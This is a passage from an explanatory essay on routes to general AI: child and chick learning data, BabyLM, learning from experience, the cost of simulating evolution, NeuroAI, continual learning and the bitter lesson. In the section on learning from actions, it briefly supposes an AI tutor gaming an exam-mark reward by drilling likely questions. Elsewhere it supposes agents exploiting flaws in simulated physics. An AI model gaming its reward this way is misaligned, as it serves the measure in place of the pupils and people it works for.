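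*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best model chose correctly 81% of the time after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people agree with the intended answer about 90% of the time. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, by the competition's organisers (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), reports that some entries did about as well on this test as a large version of Llama, Meta's language model, but worse on broader language understanding. Much of ordinary grammar can therefore be learned without trillions of words.

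Language models still struggle with rarer constructions. To turn "The boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, English speakers move "can" to the front. A learner who moved the first auxiliary verb instead would produce "Is the boy who smiling can swim?" Children learn to form such questions correctly, but Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on up to 100 million words score barely above chance on tests of question formation, and that more text within that range does not help. They note that children reach roughly adult grammar by age five, after hearing about 50 million words.

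Making the training text more like a child's experience has made surprisingly little difference. Models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored the same on a common grammar test as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. Adding pictures has not brought a clear benefit either. In the 2025 competition, the only entry trained on both images and text did worse than the organisers' own models. Current networks may be unable to use what a child gets from conversation and sight, so we cannot conclude from these results that either is unimportant to children.

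Even these small models had an advantage over children, because they could read the same text repeatedly, up to ten times under the 2025 rules. A child hears each remark once, although memory may replay some of it.

### Chicks and networks in the same room

Researchers cannot control everything a human child sees. The psychologist Justin Wood and his colleagues avoid this problem by studying newly hatched chicks, which can walk on their first day and do not need a parent. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that chicks raised with a single object learned to recognise it from new angles. Neural networks at that time usually needed at least thousands of labelled images.

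*Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023), a later study from Wood's group, made the comparison fairer. Chicks hatched in darkness and then lived alone in chambers where the only object they saw was a virtual one on a screen. After a week, the researchers tested whether the chicks recognised it from unfamiliar viewpoints. They also built a virtual copy of the chamber, recorded what an animal moving through it would see, and trained networks on those images. The networks learned without labels, by treating views close together in time as related, and solved the same recognition task as the chicks.

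Part of the apparent gap had come from counting objects instead of images. If a chick is awake for 12 hours a day and takes in ten views a second, then in a week it receives

7 × 12 × 3,600 × 10 ≈ 3 million images

of its one object. The networks matched the chicks without inheriting a bird's visual system, so this ability does not seem to require a head start from evolution. The task was narrow, though. The researchers also had to train a simple classifier to read the answer from each network, while a chick shows what it recognises by walking towards it.

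### How much data a child gets

People often say that a language model needs vastly more data than a child. For words, the sum is simple. Frank and colleagues assume 4,000 waking hours a year and found about 697 utterances an hour in their recordings. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026), which uses the same video collection, gives an average utterance length of five words. By the age of ten, a child would therefore have heard

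10 × 4,000 × 697 × 5 ≈ 140 million words.

This is probably a little high, since parents tend to record when the family is talking. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 language models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. At three quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words, about 190,000 times what the child has heard.

Vision changes the picture completely. A 2006 study led by the neuroscientist Kristin Koch estimated that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits per second. Ten years contain about 1.44 × 10^8 waking seconds, so one eye would send

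1.44 × 10^8 × 10^7 / 8 = 1.8 × 10^14 bytes,

or 180 terabytes. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has used a much higher figure of 20 million bytes per second for both eyes.

| | Child by age ten | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 140 million | 27 trillion |
| Total data, with Koch's figure for one eye | 180 terabytes | about 144 terabytes of text |
| Total data, with LeCun's figure for both eyes | 2,900 terabytes | about 144 terabytes of text |

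By this measure, the child has received at least as much data as the model and perhaps twenty times more. Neither comparison shows which learns more efficiently, because a byte of vision and a byte of text contain very different amounts of useful information. A child who looks at a wall for a minute receives tens of millions of bytes and learns almost nothing, while a sentence can convey something its author took years to learn.

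The two learners also end up knowing different things. Qwen3's text covers more than a hundred languages, along with law, medicine and programming, so much of its extra data goes towards knowledge that no ten-year-old has. The BabyLM results fit this, since models learn much of ordinary grammar from their first 10 million words. The child starts with a brain that evolution has organised. Children also choose where to look, ask questions when they are confused, and find out what happens when they drop things. Head-camera video records the results of those choices, but a network trained on it can't make such choices itself.

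### Learning from its own actions

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), leading reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that the main thing missing from systems trained on human data is experience of their own. Such systems can learn what people already know, but high-quality human data is running out, and it does not contain discoveries that nobody has made. Silver and Sutton expect future systems to learn mostly from the results of their own actions, in one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years instead of separate short conversations. These systems would use sensors and tools as well as text. Their rewards would come from measurable results, such as a student's exam marks or a patient's resting heart rate, rather than from a person's opinion of an answer.

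Their best example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that proves theorems in a formal language. It learned first from about 100,000 proofs written by people, then from around 100 million more that it generated by trying to prove statements and having a proof checker test each attempt.

Mathematics suits this method unusually well, because a computer can check an attempt quickly and a failure does no harm. If a medical treatment takes six months to show an effect, a machine can complete only 20 rounds of trial and revision in ten years, although it can run many trials at once. Measurable rewards may also miss what people want. An AI tutor rewarded for exam marks might learn to drill pupils on likely questions. Silver and Sutton propose letting users' feedback adjust which measurements count, so the process again relies on human judgement.

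Learning from one continuous stream is also technically hard. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, the report of a 2025 workshop, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) note that a language model learns during a long, expensive training period but does not change its weights while in use. Attempts to continue its training tend to damage what it has already learned. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) tests a small version of the problem by giving a network video from a child's viewpoint once, in its original order. The network learned words, but not as well as Vong's model, which went through shuffled recordings many times. The continual-learning network also stored a large share of the video for replay, so it was not strictly limited to a single viewing.

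### How rich a world must be

A machine that learns by acting needs an environment to act in. Brooks preferred the real world, but a robot there can learn only in real time, and it can break. Fellous and colleagues call for realistic artificial worlds in which simulated bodies can learn. They also suggest that general intelligence requires a body, mainly because every agreed example of it has one. This is weak evidence, because those examples also share traits that intelligence may not require, such as eating and sleeping.

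Programmers have built simulated worlds by hand and by writing rules that generate them. In 2021, DeepMind trained agents on about 700,000 different games in some 4,000 automatically generated worlds called XLand. The agents could make progress in some games they had not trained on, including forms of hide and seek, but every world used the same small set of shapes, colours and rules.

Networks can now generate less restricted worlds because they learn from video. In August 2025, Google DeepMind announced Genie 3, which turns a written description into a scene that a person or a program can move through. In February 2026, Waymo described a simulator based on Genie 3 that generates what a car's sensors would register in events too rare to practise, such as encountering a tornado. But Genie 3's scenes stayed consistent for only a few minutes, and its designers said it still could not reliably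 show several independent agents interacting.

How rich a world must be depends on what a machine is meant to learn in it. A bare chamber with one object was enough for chicks and networks to learn to recognise that object. Understanding instructions seems to need more. The blog post *What cognitive science can learn from AI* describes an experiment, led by Felix Hill, in which programs learned some combinations of words and then had to understand new ones. Programs that learned by acting in a three-dimensional world got every new combination right, while those that learned from still images did much worse. Programs trained in three dimensions also did better than those trained in two. But the post's author, who worked on the study, has seen little evidence from controlled experiments that a body or sensory experience improves a language model's performance on language alone.

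Variety can matter as much as realism. The same post describes agents that learned to work out cause and effect in new situations only if they had practised on many different causal arrangements. Even in a detailed simulation, reinforcement learning rewards whatever works there, so an agent may learn to rely on a flaw in the simulated physics and then fail in a real kitchen. Designers can reduce this risk by varying friction, weight and lighting between practice sessions, so that no single flaw is worth exploiting. Simulated human behaviour is much harder to vary in this way, because nobody has a short list of settings to change.

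### Supplying other people

Language models can already play the part of other people to some extent. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and had a language model answer survey questions as each person would. The model matched people's answers 85% as accurately as they matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. But bringing up a child is much harder than predicting survey answers, because it depends on noticing what the child has misunderstood and responding in time.

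In 2025, BabyLM let large language models teach small ones by correcting or scoring what they wrote. In the winning entry, the small model completed stories, and Llama marked them for coherence, readability and creativity. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that this kind of teaching does not yet work as well as training on ordinary text. One possible reason, based on Turing's argument about rewards, is that a mark out of ten carries far less information than a page of prose. The artificial teacher has also learned from human writing, so the small model gets human culture second-hand.

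Engineers could also have real people raise the machine. A child is awake for about 40,000 hours in ten years. At $25 an hour, constant one-to-one care would cost about $1 million, far less than training a leading AI model. The developer would only have to pay this once, because it could copy the finished machine. The greater difficulty is time. Turing expected that people would need to try many child machines before finding a good one, and if each trial took ten years, even a few failures would take up a researcher's career. Engineers can speed up a simulated world, but not a human carer. Researchers would also have to learn from the trials which parts of care matter, which the Bucharest experiment did not settle.

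### What it would cost to rerun evolution

Engineers could try to evolve a child machine instead of designing one. Turing compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in its design to mutation, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. Taken literally, the idea means simulating a population of creatures over many generations until some of them become intelligent.

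Estimates of the cost multiply the number of animals alive at one time by the computation in each nervous system and by the time evolution took. In *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom start with about 10^19 living insects, some of which have nearly a million neurons. This gives a generous total of 10^25 neurons. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second, and a billion years, longer than nervous systems have existed, is about 3 × 10^16 seconds. The total is

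10^25 × 10^3 × 3 × 10^16 = 3 × 10^44 operations.

Modelling each neuron's electrical behaviour in more detail would multiply this figure by about a thousand. Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI timelines for the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated a lower figure, about 10^41, in a 2020 report. Assuming 10^21 worm-like animals whose nervous systems each perform 10,000 operations per second gives a result close to Cotra's.

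Even 10^41 operations is far out of reach. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the largest training run of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 operations, 200 trillion times fewer. At 10^12 operations per joule, roughly the efficiency of good AI chips in the mid-2020s, the calculation would use 10^29 joules, or more than 150 million years of the world's present energy use.

These totals are so large mainly because they include every animal for the whole period, though most of those animals contributed nothing to human intelligence. But the totals cover only nervous systems. The animals would also need bodies, food, predators and weather, and simulating these could take more computation than simulating the brains.

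Engineers would look for shortcuts. Natural selection favors whatever helps organisms survive and reproduce, so much of it acts on traits like disease resistance, whereas an experimenter could select for intelligence directly. Turing added that an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change to correct it, without waiting for a lucky mutation. Engineers could also start with a design that already works, such as a modern neural network, and let each candidate learn by efficient methods during its lifetime. Reducing 10^41 operations to 10^26 would require a 10^15-fold saving, which five independent shortcuts could supply if each cut the number of operations a thousandfold.

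Nobody knows whether such savings are available. Selecting for intelligence is difficult because no one has a test that would show which of two simulated worms is more likely to have intelligent descendants. If experimenters reward the worm that solves mazes fastest, they may get only excellent maze-solvers. Natural selection avoided this problem without foresight because animals' surroundings kept changing and included other evolving animals, but engineers would most like to leave those features out.

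### Why our own existence may mislead us

All these estimates assume that evolution would produce intelligence again if someone repeated it on the same scale. Shulman and Bostrom warn against inferring this from what happened on Earth, because Earth is a biased sample. Even if intelligent life arose on only one in 10^20 suitable planets, it would still arise somewhere in a large enough universe, and anyone who asked how hard it was to evolve would be living on a planet where it had. They would see that every step toward intelligence had succeeded there, just as they would if intelligence arose almost everywhere.

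The computation required could be far greater, because the figure of 10^41 operations covers one planet's history, including any luck that helped produce intelligence. If only one such history in a million led to intelligence, an engineer who repeated the whole process without shortcuts would need about a million attempts on average, or 10^47 operations.

How far to correct for this bias depends on an unsettled question about probability. Some philosophers think our own existence is evidence for theories on which more observers exist. That would favour the view that intelligence evolves easily, since the universe would then contain more observers. Others think we should reason only as if we were picked at random from the observers that exist, whatever their number. In that case, our existence is little evidence of how common observers are.

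Animals outside our ancestry offer evidence that avoids much of the bias. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a very simple nervous system, yet octopuses evolved large brains and can solve problems such as opening jars. Humans could have existed even if octopuses had stayed as simple as clams, so our existence does not explain octopus intelligence. Crows provide similar evidence, although their common ancestor with humans was already a vertebrate with a brain.

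Shulman and Bostrom take such cases as a sign that evolution can produce fairly sophisticated nervous systems from simple ones without extraordinary luck. This inference does not cover the steps before nervous systems, which engineers could skip, or the last step from clever animals to people who use language and build on one another's discoveries. That last step is known only in our own lineage, where the bias is strongest.

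## Borrowing the brain's principles

Engineers may be able to use the brain's methods even if they cannot copy a grown brain or repeat the process that formed it. On this view, AGI needs some of the ways a brain learns and predicts, but not its wiring or life history. Researchers call this approach NeuroAI. Its supporters point out that several of AI's central ideas came from the study of animals. Sceptics answer that those ideas worked only after engineers changed them, and that computing power and data have mattered more.

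### What AI has borrowed

Hubel and Wiesel, who studied kittens with one eye closed, also found that each cell in the visual cortex responds to a small patch of the scene. Some cells respond to an edge only in one exact position, while others respond to the same edge anywhere nearby. Around 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima arranged artificial units modeled on these cells in layers, and Yann LeCun later developed the design into convolutional networks that could read handwriting.

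Engineers departed from biology in two ways. First, they used the same filters across the whole image, although a brain has no known way to copy the strength of one synapse to thousands of others. A filter of 5 × 5 pixels has only 25 weights to learn, however large the image, while connecting every pixel of a 28 × 28 image to each of 784 units would take 784² = 614,656 weights. Second, LeCun trained his networks by backpropagation, and neuroscientists still do not know whether brains do anything equivalent.

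Reward-prediction learning has a more tangled history. Let V(s) be the reward that a learner expects to follow from situation s. If it then receives a reward r and finds itself in situation s′, its prediction error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where γ, usually a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The learner raises V(s) when δ is positive and lowers it when δ is negative. Suppose that a light always comes on just before a drop of juice worth 1, and that γ = 1. At first the juice is a surprise, so δ = 1. Once the animal has learned what the light means, the surprise moves to the light, and the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice fails to arrive, the error is −1. Some of a monkey's dopamine neurons follow the same pattern, with a burst of firing for a positive error and a pause for a negative one.

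Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed reinforcement learning in the 1980s, largely from studies of how animals learn. Neuroscientists recognised its match with dopamine only in the 1990s, and the method then helped them to explain the brain. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), though, credit it to insights into both animal behaviour and neural activity in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*. Engineers also simplified animal learning, since most of their programs learn from a single reward signal. Even a fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, according to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*.

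DeepMind's 2013 system for learning to play Atari video games combined reward prediction with replay. In a resting rat, replay occurs when place cells in the hippocampus fire again, often in the order of a route the rat has taken. DeepMind's program similarly stored its most recent million frames of play and kept learning from them. But it drew them at random, because successive frames are so alike that learning from them in order makes training unstable. The computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had already described learning from stored experience in 1992, before the best-known recordings of replay in rats, so neuroscience's contribution was partly to encourage the use of an idea that computer science already had.

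Researchers disagree about whether attention, the key mechanism in today's language models, was borrowed from the brain. Fellous and colleagues, in an October 2026 draft, trace it to the way the cortex gives more processing to relevant inputs, while Asterisk holds that the design of these models owes little to the brain. According to Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works*, Yoshua Bengio's group admired people's ability to concentrate on one thing and wanted a network that could, for instance, pick out the noun to which a pronoun refers. However, backpropagation cannot trace an error back through an all-or-nothing choice. Instead of selecting one word, the group therefore gave every word some weight, perhaps 80% to one noun and 20% to another.

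Each of these borrowed ideas can be stated in a sentence or two, which supports the view that principles matter more than details. It gives less support to the hope that today's detailed brain maps and recordings will produce many more such ideas. Zador and colleagues concede that AI often draws on neuroscience findings that are decades old. They blame a shortage of researchers trained in both fields, but the simplest ideas may already have been borrowed.

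### Starting with animals

To revive the exchange, Zador and colleagues propose an "embodied Turing test". An artificial animal, simulated or robotic, passes if observers cannot tell its behaviour from that of the real species. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam. Researchers would start with worms and flies, then move on to fish, rodents and finally primates. They would use recordings of real animals to design the artificial animals' controllers and score their behaviour.

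The plan relies on an argument from evolutionary time. Animals have been refining perception and movement for more than 500 million years, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. Zador and colleagues infer that most of the work lies in matching animals, and that the remaining step to human intelligence would be much smaller. But the time evolution took to produce an ability is a poor guide to how hard it is to engineer. Arithmetic and chess are both recent and easy to mechanise. A machine might also achieve abstract thought without first matching animals' abilities, and language models have made a lot of progress towards this.

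The proposal identifies a real weakness in current AI. Fellous and colleagues write that AI can pass the bar exam but cannot clear a dinner table and wash the dishes, and that no system can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. They attribute this partly to robot design, in which one team builds a rigid body and another writes the software to control it. In animals, the body and brain evolved together, and the body reduces what the nervous system has to control. Tendons, for example, store energy and release it at each step. A human fingertip has about 240 touch receptors per square centimetre, which can detect an egg beginning to slip before it falls.

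Fellous and colleagues hypothesise that general intelligence requires a body, though a body may not be enough. This depends heavily on how they define "general intelligence" and "body". In their January 2026 report, they include simulated bodies, so a program acting in a virtual world could qualify. They also suggest thinking of intelligence broadly, as behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce in a changing environment. Something without a body could hardly be intelligent by that standard, but this would follow mostly from the definition. They allow that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, and say that a body may be the key to the "actual" kind. Definitions of AGI based on performance don't distinguish between the two.

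Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist who took part in the workshop, would drop the term AGI because it now covers two goals. One is a system that can do most economically valuable work, which he thinks language models and software tools are bringing close. The other is a human-like mind that learns throughout its life, simulates outcomes internally and has some form of body. People who agree about what current systems can do still disagree about how near AGI is because they have different goals in mind.

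### Models of the world

Supporters of embodiment mostly agree on what a body would give a machine, which is a better world model. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, define a world model by two parts. One is a set of hidden states z, such as where a cup is and how fragile it is. The other is a rule for how those states change when the agent takes an action a:

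z(t+1) = f(z(t), a(t)).

Someone asked to pass a fragile cup uses such a rule to predict what would happen if they gripped it too hard.

Children form models like this by handling things, and learn words for what they already partly understand. Pezzulo and colleagues argue that AI developers do the reverse. Engineers build many robot controllers by starting with a language model, then adding images and finally movements, which make up a tiny part of the training. Pezzulo's team wants future machines to explore first and build language on what they learn.

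Part of their evidence is that the brain seems to use its navigation circuits for other kinds of thinking. In one experiment, rats held down a lever while a tone changed in pitch, and released it at a target pitch. Some of their place cells also fired at particular pitches. When people made inferences about the competence and popularity of fictional characters, scans of a related region showed a pattern typical of movement through space. Movement also helps align this partly innate navigation system with an animal's surroundings.

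These findings suggest how evolution built abstract thought from older parts, but not that a machine must do the same. Training on text can also produce something like a map. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that they could estimate the latitude and longitude of cities from the internal activity of Meta's language model Llama 2. Knowing where cities are does not teach physical skills such as picking up a cup, though, and the case for learning by acting is much stronger for those skills than for thought in general.

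LeCun has a specific design for learning a world model. A system that predicts every dot of the next video frame wastes effort on things like the glints on roadside grass. In LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, an encoder E first reduces a scene to a short list of numbers, ideally keeping a car's position and speed and dropping the grass. A predictor P then estimates what the encoder will produce for a later scene. If x is the present scene, y the later one and a the action taken in between, training reduces the error

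‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖².

An encoder that turned every scene into the same list of numbers would reduce this error to zero but be useless. Designers prevent this in various ways, such as penalising an encoder whose output hardly varies. To plan, the system predicts the result of several possible series of actions and chooses the one that ends closest to its goal.

In June 2025, Meta published V-JEPA 2, a network trained on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings paired with data on the arm's movements. The network could then control arms in two laboratories that had not appeared in its training. It successfully picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts, although people had to give it pictures of the intermediate steps. The result shows that prediction without words can guide action. It is weaker support for learning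 by acting, because the network was trained on about 16,000 hours of video for every hour of robot movement.

LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to pursue such systems at a new company. According to The Decoder, he argued in a public debate with Adam Brown of Google DeepMind that predicting pieces of text cannot capture the continuous, physical world. Brown replied that current language models could keep becoming more capable as they are made larger. Both could be right if text is enough for most intellectual work but not for physical tasks such as housework.

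### Learning without forgetting

Animals also keep learning throughout their lives. Fellous and colleagues contrast a doctor, who improves with each patient, with a program for reading medical scans, which does worse at a hospital with different scanners and cannot correct itself.

A neural network uses the same weights for many tasks, so learning a new task can make it worse at an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, a tiny network might multiply two inputs by the weights w₁ and w₂ and add the results. It first learns to output 1 for the input (1, 0), ending with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. It then has to learn to output 3 for the input (1, 1), for which it currently outputs 1. Ordinary training increases both weights equally, to w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. The network now gets the new task right but outputs 2 for the old one. If training had changed only w₂, it would have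 reached w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, which is right for both.

In 2017 DeepMind researchers introduced a method that does roughly this. They took the idea from evidence that brains stabilise some synapses after learning. While the network learns a new task, the method adds a penalty to its error:

(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)².

Here wᵢ* is the value of a weight after the old task, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on it, and λ sets how strictly to protect earlier learning. But every protected weight leaves less room for new learning.

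A later method spreads knowledge across many memory slots so that learning new facts disturbs less of it. In October 2025, researchers at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, gave a language model a large set of these slots, with only a few used at a time. To teach the model new facts, they changed only the slots it used unusually heavily when processing those facts. Its score on a test of general questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% when they retrained all the weights of an ordinary model on the same facts.

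According to Fellous and colleagues, most deployed systems still did not use methods like these a year later. Developers work around the gap by letting a model keep written notes, search its past conversations, or read a lot of material before answering. Notes are good for recording a customer's name or the history of a project, but they are less suited to a skill such as a factory worker's ability to hear that a machine is about to fail. Companies also retrain their models from time to time. Unlike an animal's learning, the result can be copied, so once engineers have taught driving software about an unusual junction, they can send the update to every car.

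Fellous and colleagues suggest imitating two more features of the brain. One is having connections that change at different speeds, so that fast ones can store new information while slow ones preserve old information. The other is neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as dopamine affect when and how much a circuit learns. They present both ideas as research directions rather than tested designs, and have not shown that continual learning requires either.

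### Whether a brain's learning method is simple

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks engineers could build a brain-like AGI long before anyone understands the brain. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, he calls building one "dramatically easier" than understanding the brain. He starts by dividing the brain into two parts. A learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and hippocampus, can do little at birth and acquires nearly all its knowledge from experience. A steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely innate and supplies the rewards and reflexes that guide this learning. Most of an adult brain's complexity lies in what the learning subsystem has learned, so an engineer would need only its learning method and could leave the rest to training.

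Byrnes compares this to knowing how to train a convolutional network. AlexNet, which made such networks famous in 2012, has about 60 million weights, and nobody can say what each one does. Yet a single short rule sets them all:

w ← w − η ∂E/∂w,

the usual adjustment to reduce the error E, with η setting the size of each step. A training program of 1,000 lines with 40 characters each would take up 40,000 bytes, while the weights, at four bytes each, take up 240 million. The learned part is 6,000 times as large as the program that produced it, and a programmer can write the program without being able to read the weights.

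Cells can also do simple things in complicated ways. A cluster of about 30 neurons keeps the teeth in a crab's stomach grinding rhythmically, and biologists have studied it for decades without fully explaining it. A programmer can produce a rhythm with sin(2πft). In 2004 Eve Marder's laboratory simulated about 20 million versions of a simplified form of the crab's circuit. More than 400,000 of them produced realistic rhythms, often with very different settings, so a good rhythm does not depend on one exact group of settings.

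But the crab is an easy case because anyone can see what its circuit is for. Nobody can yet say in similar terms what a patch of human cortex computes, so an engineer doesn't know which simple program to write in its place. AlexNet is also a favourable example, because people invented its learning rule and so knew it was short. The cortex looks broadly similar throughout, which is some evidence for a common method, but its regions also differ in their layers and cell types.

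AlexNet's program would have learned nothing useful without 1.2 million labelled photographs, and the brain's counterpart to those labels may be complex. Asterisk reports a 2023 study that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if much of the brain's detailed evolved design were for steering. A young songbird's dopamine neurons signal whether each note comes closer to a song it has memorised from an older bird, but the same circuits suppress these error signals when it sings to a mate. Producing a reward like that takes considerable machinery. Asterisk argues that AI has largely mastered architectures and learning rules, and that neuroscience still has most to teach about training signals. Byrnes can reply that an AGI needs some rewards but not the whole human set, since it has no need to feel hungry,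 though nobody knows which ones it could do without.

Other researchers think that Byrnes's approach would leave out something essential. In the January report by Fellous and colleagues, the engineer Abhronil Sengupta wants artificial networks to include the branches of neurons and the glial cells that surround them. Alexander Ororbia, a computer scientist, argues that software cannot be separated from the body that runs it. He also argues, much as Jaeger does, that intelligence grows out of an organism's efforts to keep itself going. In a 2021 study relevant to the branches, a team led by David Beniaguev in Jerusalem trained ordinary artificial networks to reproduce the output of a detailed model of one cortical neuron, which took five to eight layers of units. So a neuron does much more than a single artificial unit, but standard units could still reproduce its behaviour using more computation.

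Byrnes's claim remains a forecast, because nobody has built the algorithm. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes estimated that researchers could plausibly work out the learning subsystem well enough within a decade or two, though he allowed it might take longer. Even a short program may take a long time to work out. About 30 years passed between Hubel and Wiesel's first reports on the visual cortex and LeCun's handwriting networks, though the principle they share takes only a few lines to state.

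### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, who helped invent reward-prediction learning, argued in 2019 that general methods that use ever more computing power, namely search and learning, eventually beat systems built around researchers' own understanding of a problem. Many people read this "bitter lesson" as a case against NeuroAI. Chess was one of Sutton's examples. Many researchers had hoped to capture how people understand the game, but the computer that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search.

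In 2020 researchers at Google compared convolutional networks, which borrow an idea from the visual cortex, with transformers, the attention-based design behind language models. Transformers assume much less about how images are structured. The convolutional networks did better when both were trained on about a million images, but the transformers did better with 300 million. The borrowed idea was valuable when data were scarce, but enough data made up for its absence.

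The bitter lesson is compatible with borrowing some ideas from the brain. Sutton objected to building in the contents of thought, such as what makes a good chess position, and recommended building in methods for discovering them. Learning from reward is one such method, and it came from the study of animals. JEPA and the algorithm Byrnes hopes to find are also general learning methods. The two sides disagree over whether the general methods now in use are enough to reach AGI, and each has made some predictions.

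| Prediction | Who made it | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General methods with more computation will keep overtaking built-in insight | Sutton, 2019 | Correct for language and images, but not yet shown for household robots |
| Most of the work towards human-level AI lies in matching animals' physical skills | Zador and colleagues, 2022 | Physical skill has proved hard, but AI has advanced much further in abstract work without it |
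| Language models will not scale to true general intelligence, and developers will turn to brain-like designs that learn continually | Byrnes | Undecided, since models still improve rapidly and most still do not learn in use |
| Language models are nearing a plateau because they lack bodies | Seong Jong Yoo, a student at the 2025 workshop | Wrong so far |
| The first human-like AI will appear by the mid-2030s and will not be a language model | Kanan | Too early to judge |

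Fellous and colleagues accept that language models now solve open problems in mathematics and that further scaling may well bring more gains. They say new designs will be needed "whether the current paradigm plateaus in three years or in fifteen". That may be sensible advice on research funding, but no result in the next decade could count against it.

Robots are the best remaining test of whether data alone is enough. The bitter lesson implies that they will improve much as language models did once developers have enough recordings of physical action. NeuroAI's supporters expect that robots will also need better bodies, touch and layered control. The failure of household robots does not yet prove either side right, because nobody has collected data on handling objects at anything like the scale of the internet.

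### Brain-like chips

Neuromorphic hardware copies some of the brain's ways of saving energy. An ordinary chip moves data back and forth between its processor and a separate memory, and in most networks it updates every unit at each step. A neuron stores information at its synapses and spends most of its time silent. Zador and colleagues note that typical cells in the cortex may fire less than once a second, and that a whole human brain runs on about 20 watts. Over 20 years that comes to

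20 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 3.5 million watt-hours,

or 3.5 megawatt-hours. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours, nearly 300 times as much, although one round of training served a great many users.

A more efficient chip does not make a program more intelligent. Two chips that run the same network to the same precision give the same answers, even if one uses less power. AGI also doesn't have to be as efficient as a brain to be useful. A machine that used 10,000 times as much power as a brain would draw 200 kilowatts. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost $20 an hour, about the wage of many human workers. Efficiency matters much more for a robot that carries its own battery.

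Tobi Delbruck, who designs neuromorphic sensors and chips at ETH Zurich, wrote in the January report by Fellous and colleagues that "slavishly imitating the brain was holding us back". He was writing about hardware, not routes to AGI. Digital chips had kept improving and were easier to design and manufacture on a large scale than mixed digital-analogue circuits. Delbruck still expects phones and robots to compute only when something changes, as the brain does.

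Hardware could affect ability indirectly, by determining which ideas researchers can practically test. Jason Eshraghian, another contributor to the report, argues that promising theories from neuroscience are neglected because they run badly on graphics processors, which are good at multiplying large, full tables of numbers. Networks that suit those processors receive the money and attention, so they improve. If Eshraghian is right, today's methods succeeded partly because they suited the available chips, and we can infer less from the bitter lesson about brain-like methods that nobody has been able to run at the same scale.

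## Whether general intelligence requires the brain's route

No brain-based approach has yet produced a general intelligence. That would be decisive if the necessity premise were true, meaning that no other approach could produce one. By late 2026, machines built quite differently were solving famous mathematical problems, so there are now results as well as arguments to test the premise against.

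### What a single example can prove

Human brains prove that general intelligence is physically possible. They do not show how many other ways there are to produce it. The same limit applies to the suggestion by Fellous and colleagues that general intelligence requires a body because every agreed example has one. Evolution would have left us with that pattern whether or not bodies are necessary. Let N be the claim that general intelligence requires a body, and let E be the observation that every naturally occurring example has one. Evolution builds only living organisms, and they all have bodies, so

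P(E | N) / P(E | not N) ≈ 1 / 1 = 1.

Evidence that is equally likely on both views favours neither. Until engineers began to build thinking machines, nobody could have observed an exception.

Differences between people are more informative, because some people lack experiences that usually accompany the development of intelligence. Children with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that severely weakens the muscles, generally develop normal intelligence, though some never crawl or walk. Their development, like Helen Keller's, suggests that a human mind can form without some of the usual experience, though none of these children lacked all of it.

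### Birds and aeroplanes

People who reject the necessity premise often point out that aeroplanes fly without feathers or flapping. Blake Richards, a contributor to the January report by Fellous and colleagues, draws the comparison more carefully. Birds and aeroplanes are built differently but face the same problems of lift and friction. Brains and AI systems likewise share problems, including control, representation and credit assignment (working out which of many internal settings are responsible for a result).

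In the case of flight, engineers can write the shared problem down. A wing of area S, moving at speed v through air of density ρ, produces a lift of

L = ½ρv²SC,

where C depends on the wing's shape and angle. To stay level, a flyer needs lift equal to its weight. With C = 0.5, a swift that weighs 40 grams and has 0.016 square metres of wing must fly at about 9 metres per second. A light aircraft of 1,100 kilograms with 16 square metres of wing must fly at about 47. The equation applies equally to both, and it contains no term for feathers. Around 1800, the English engineer George Cayley realised that a machine could have fixed wings for lift and a separate source of thrust, although a bird's wings provide both.

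Nobody has an equation like this for general intelligence. Richards's problems are plausible requirements, but no one can show that the list is complete, or that a complete list would leave out growing up in a body. The comparison therefore shows that a natural example can have features its function does not require, such as feathers for flight, but it does not show which features of the brain general intelligence requires.

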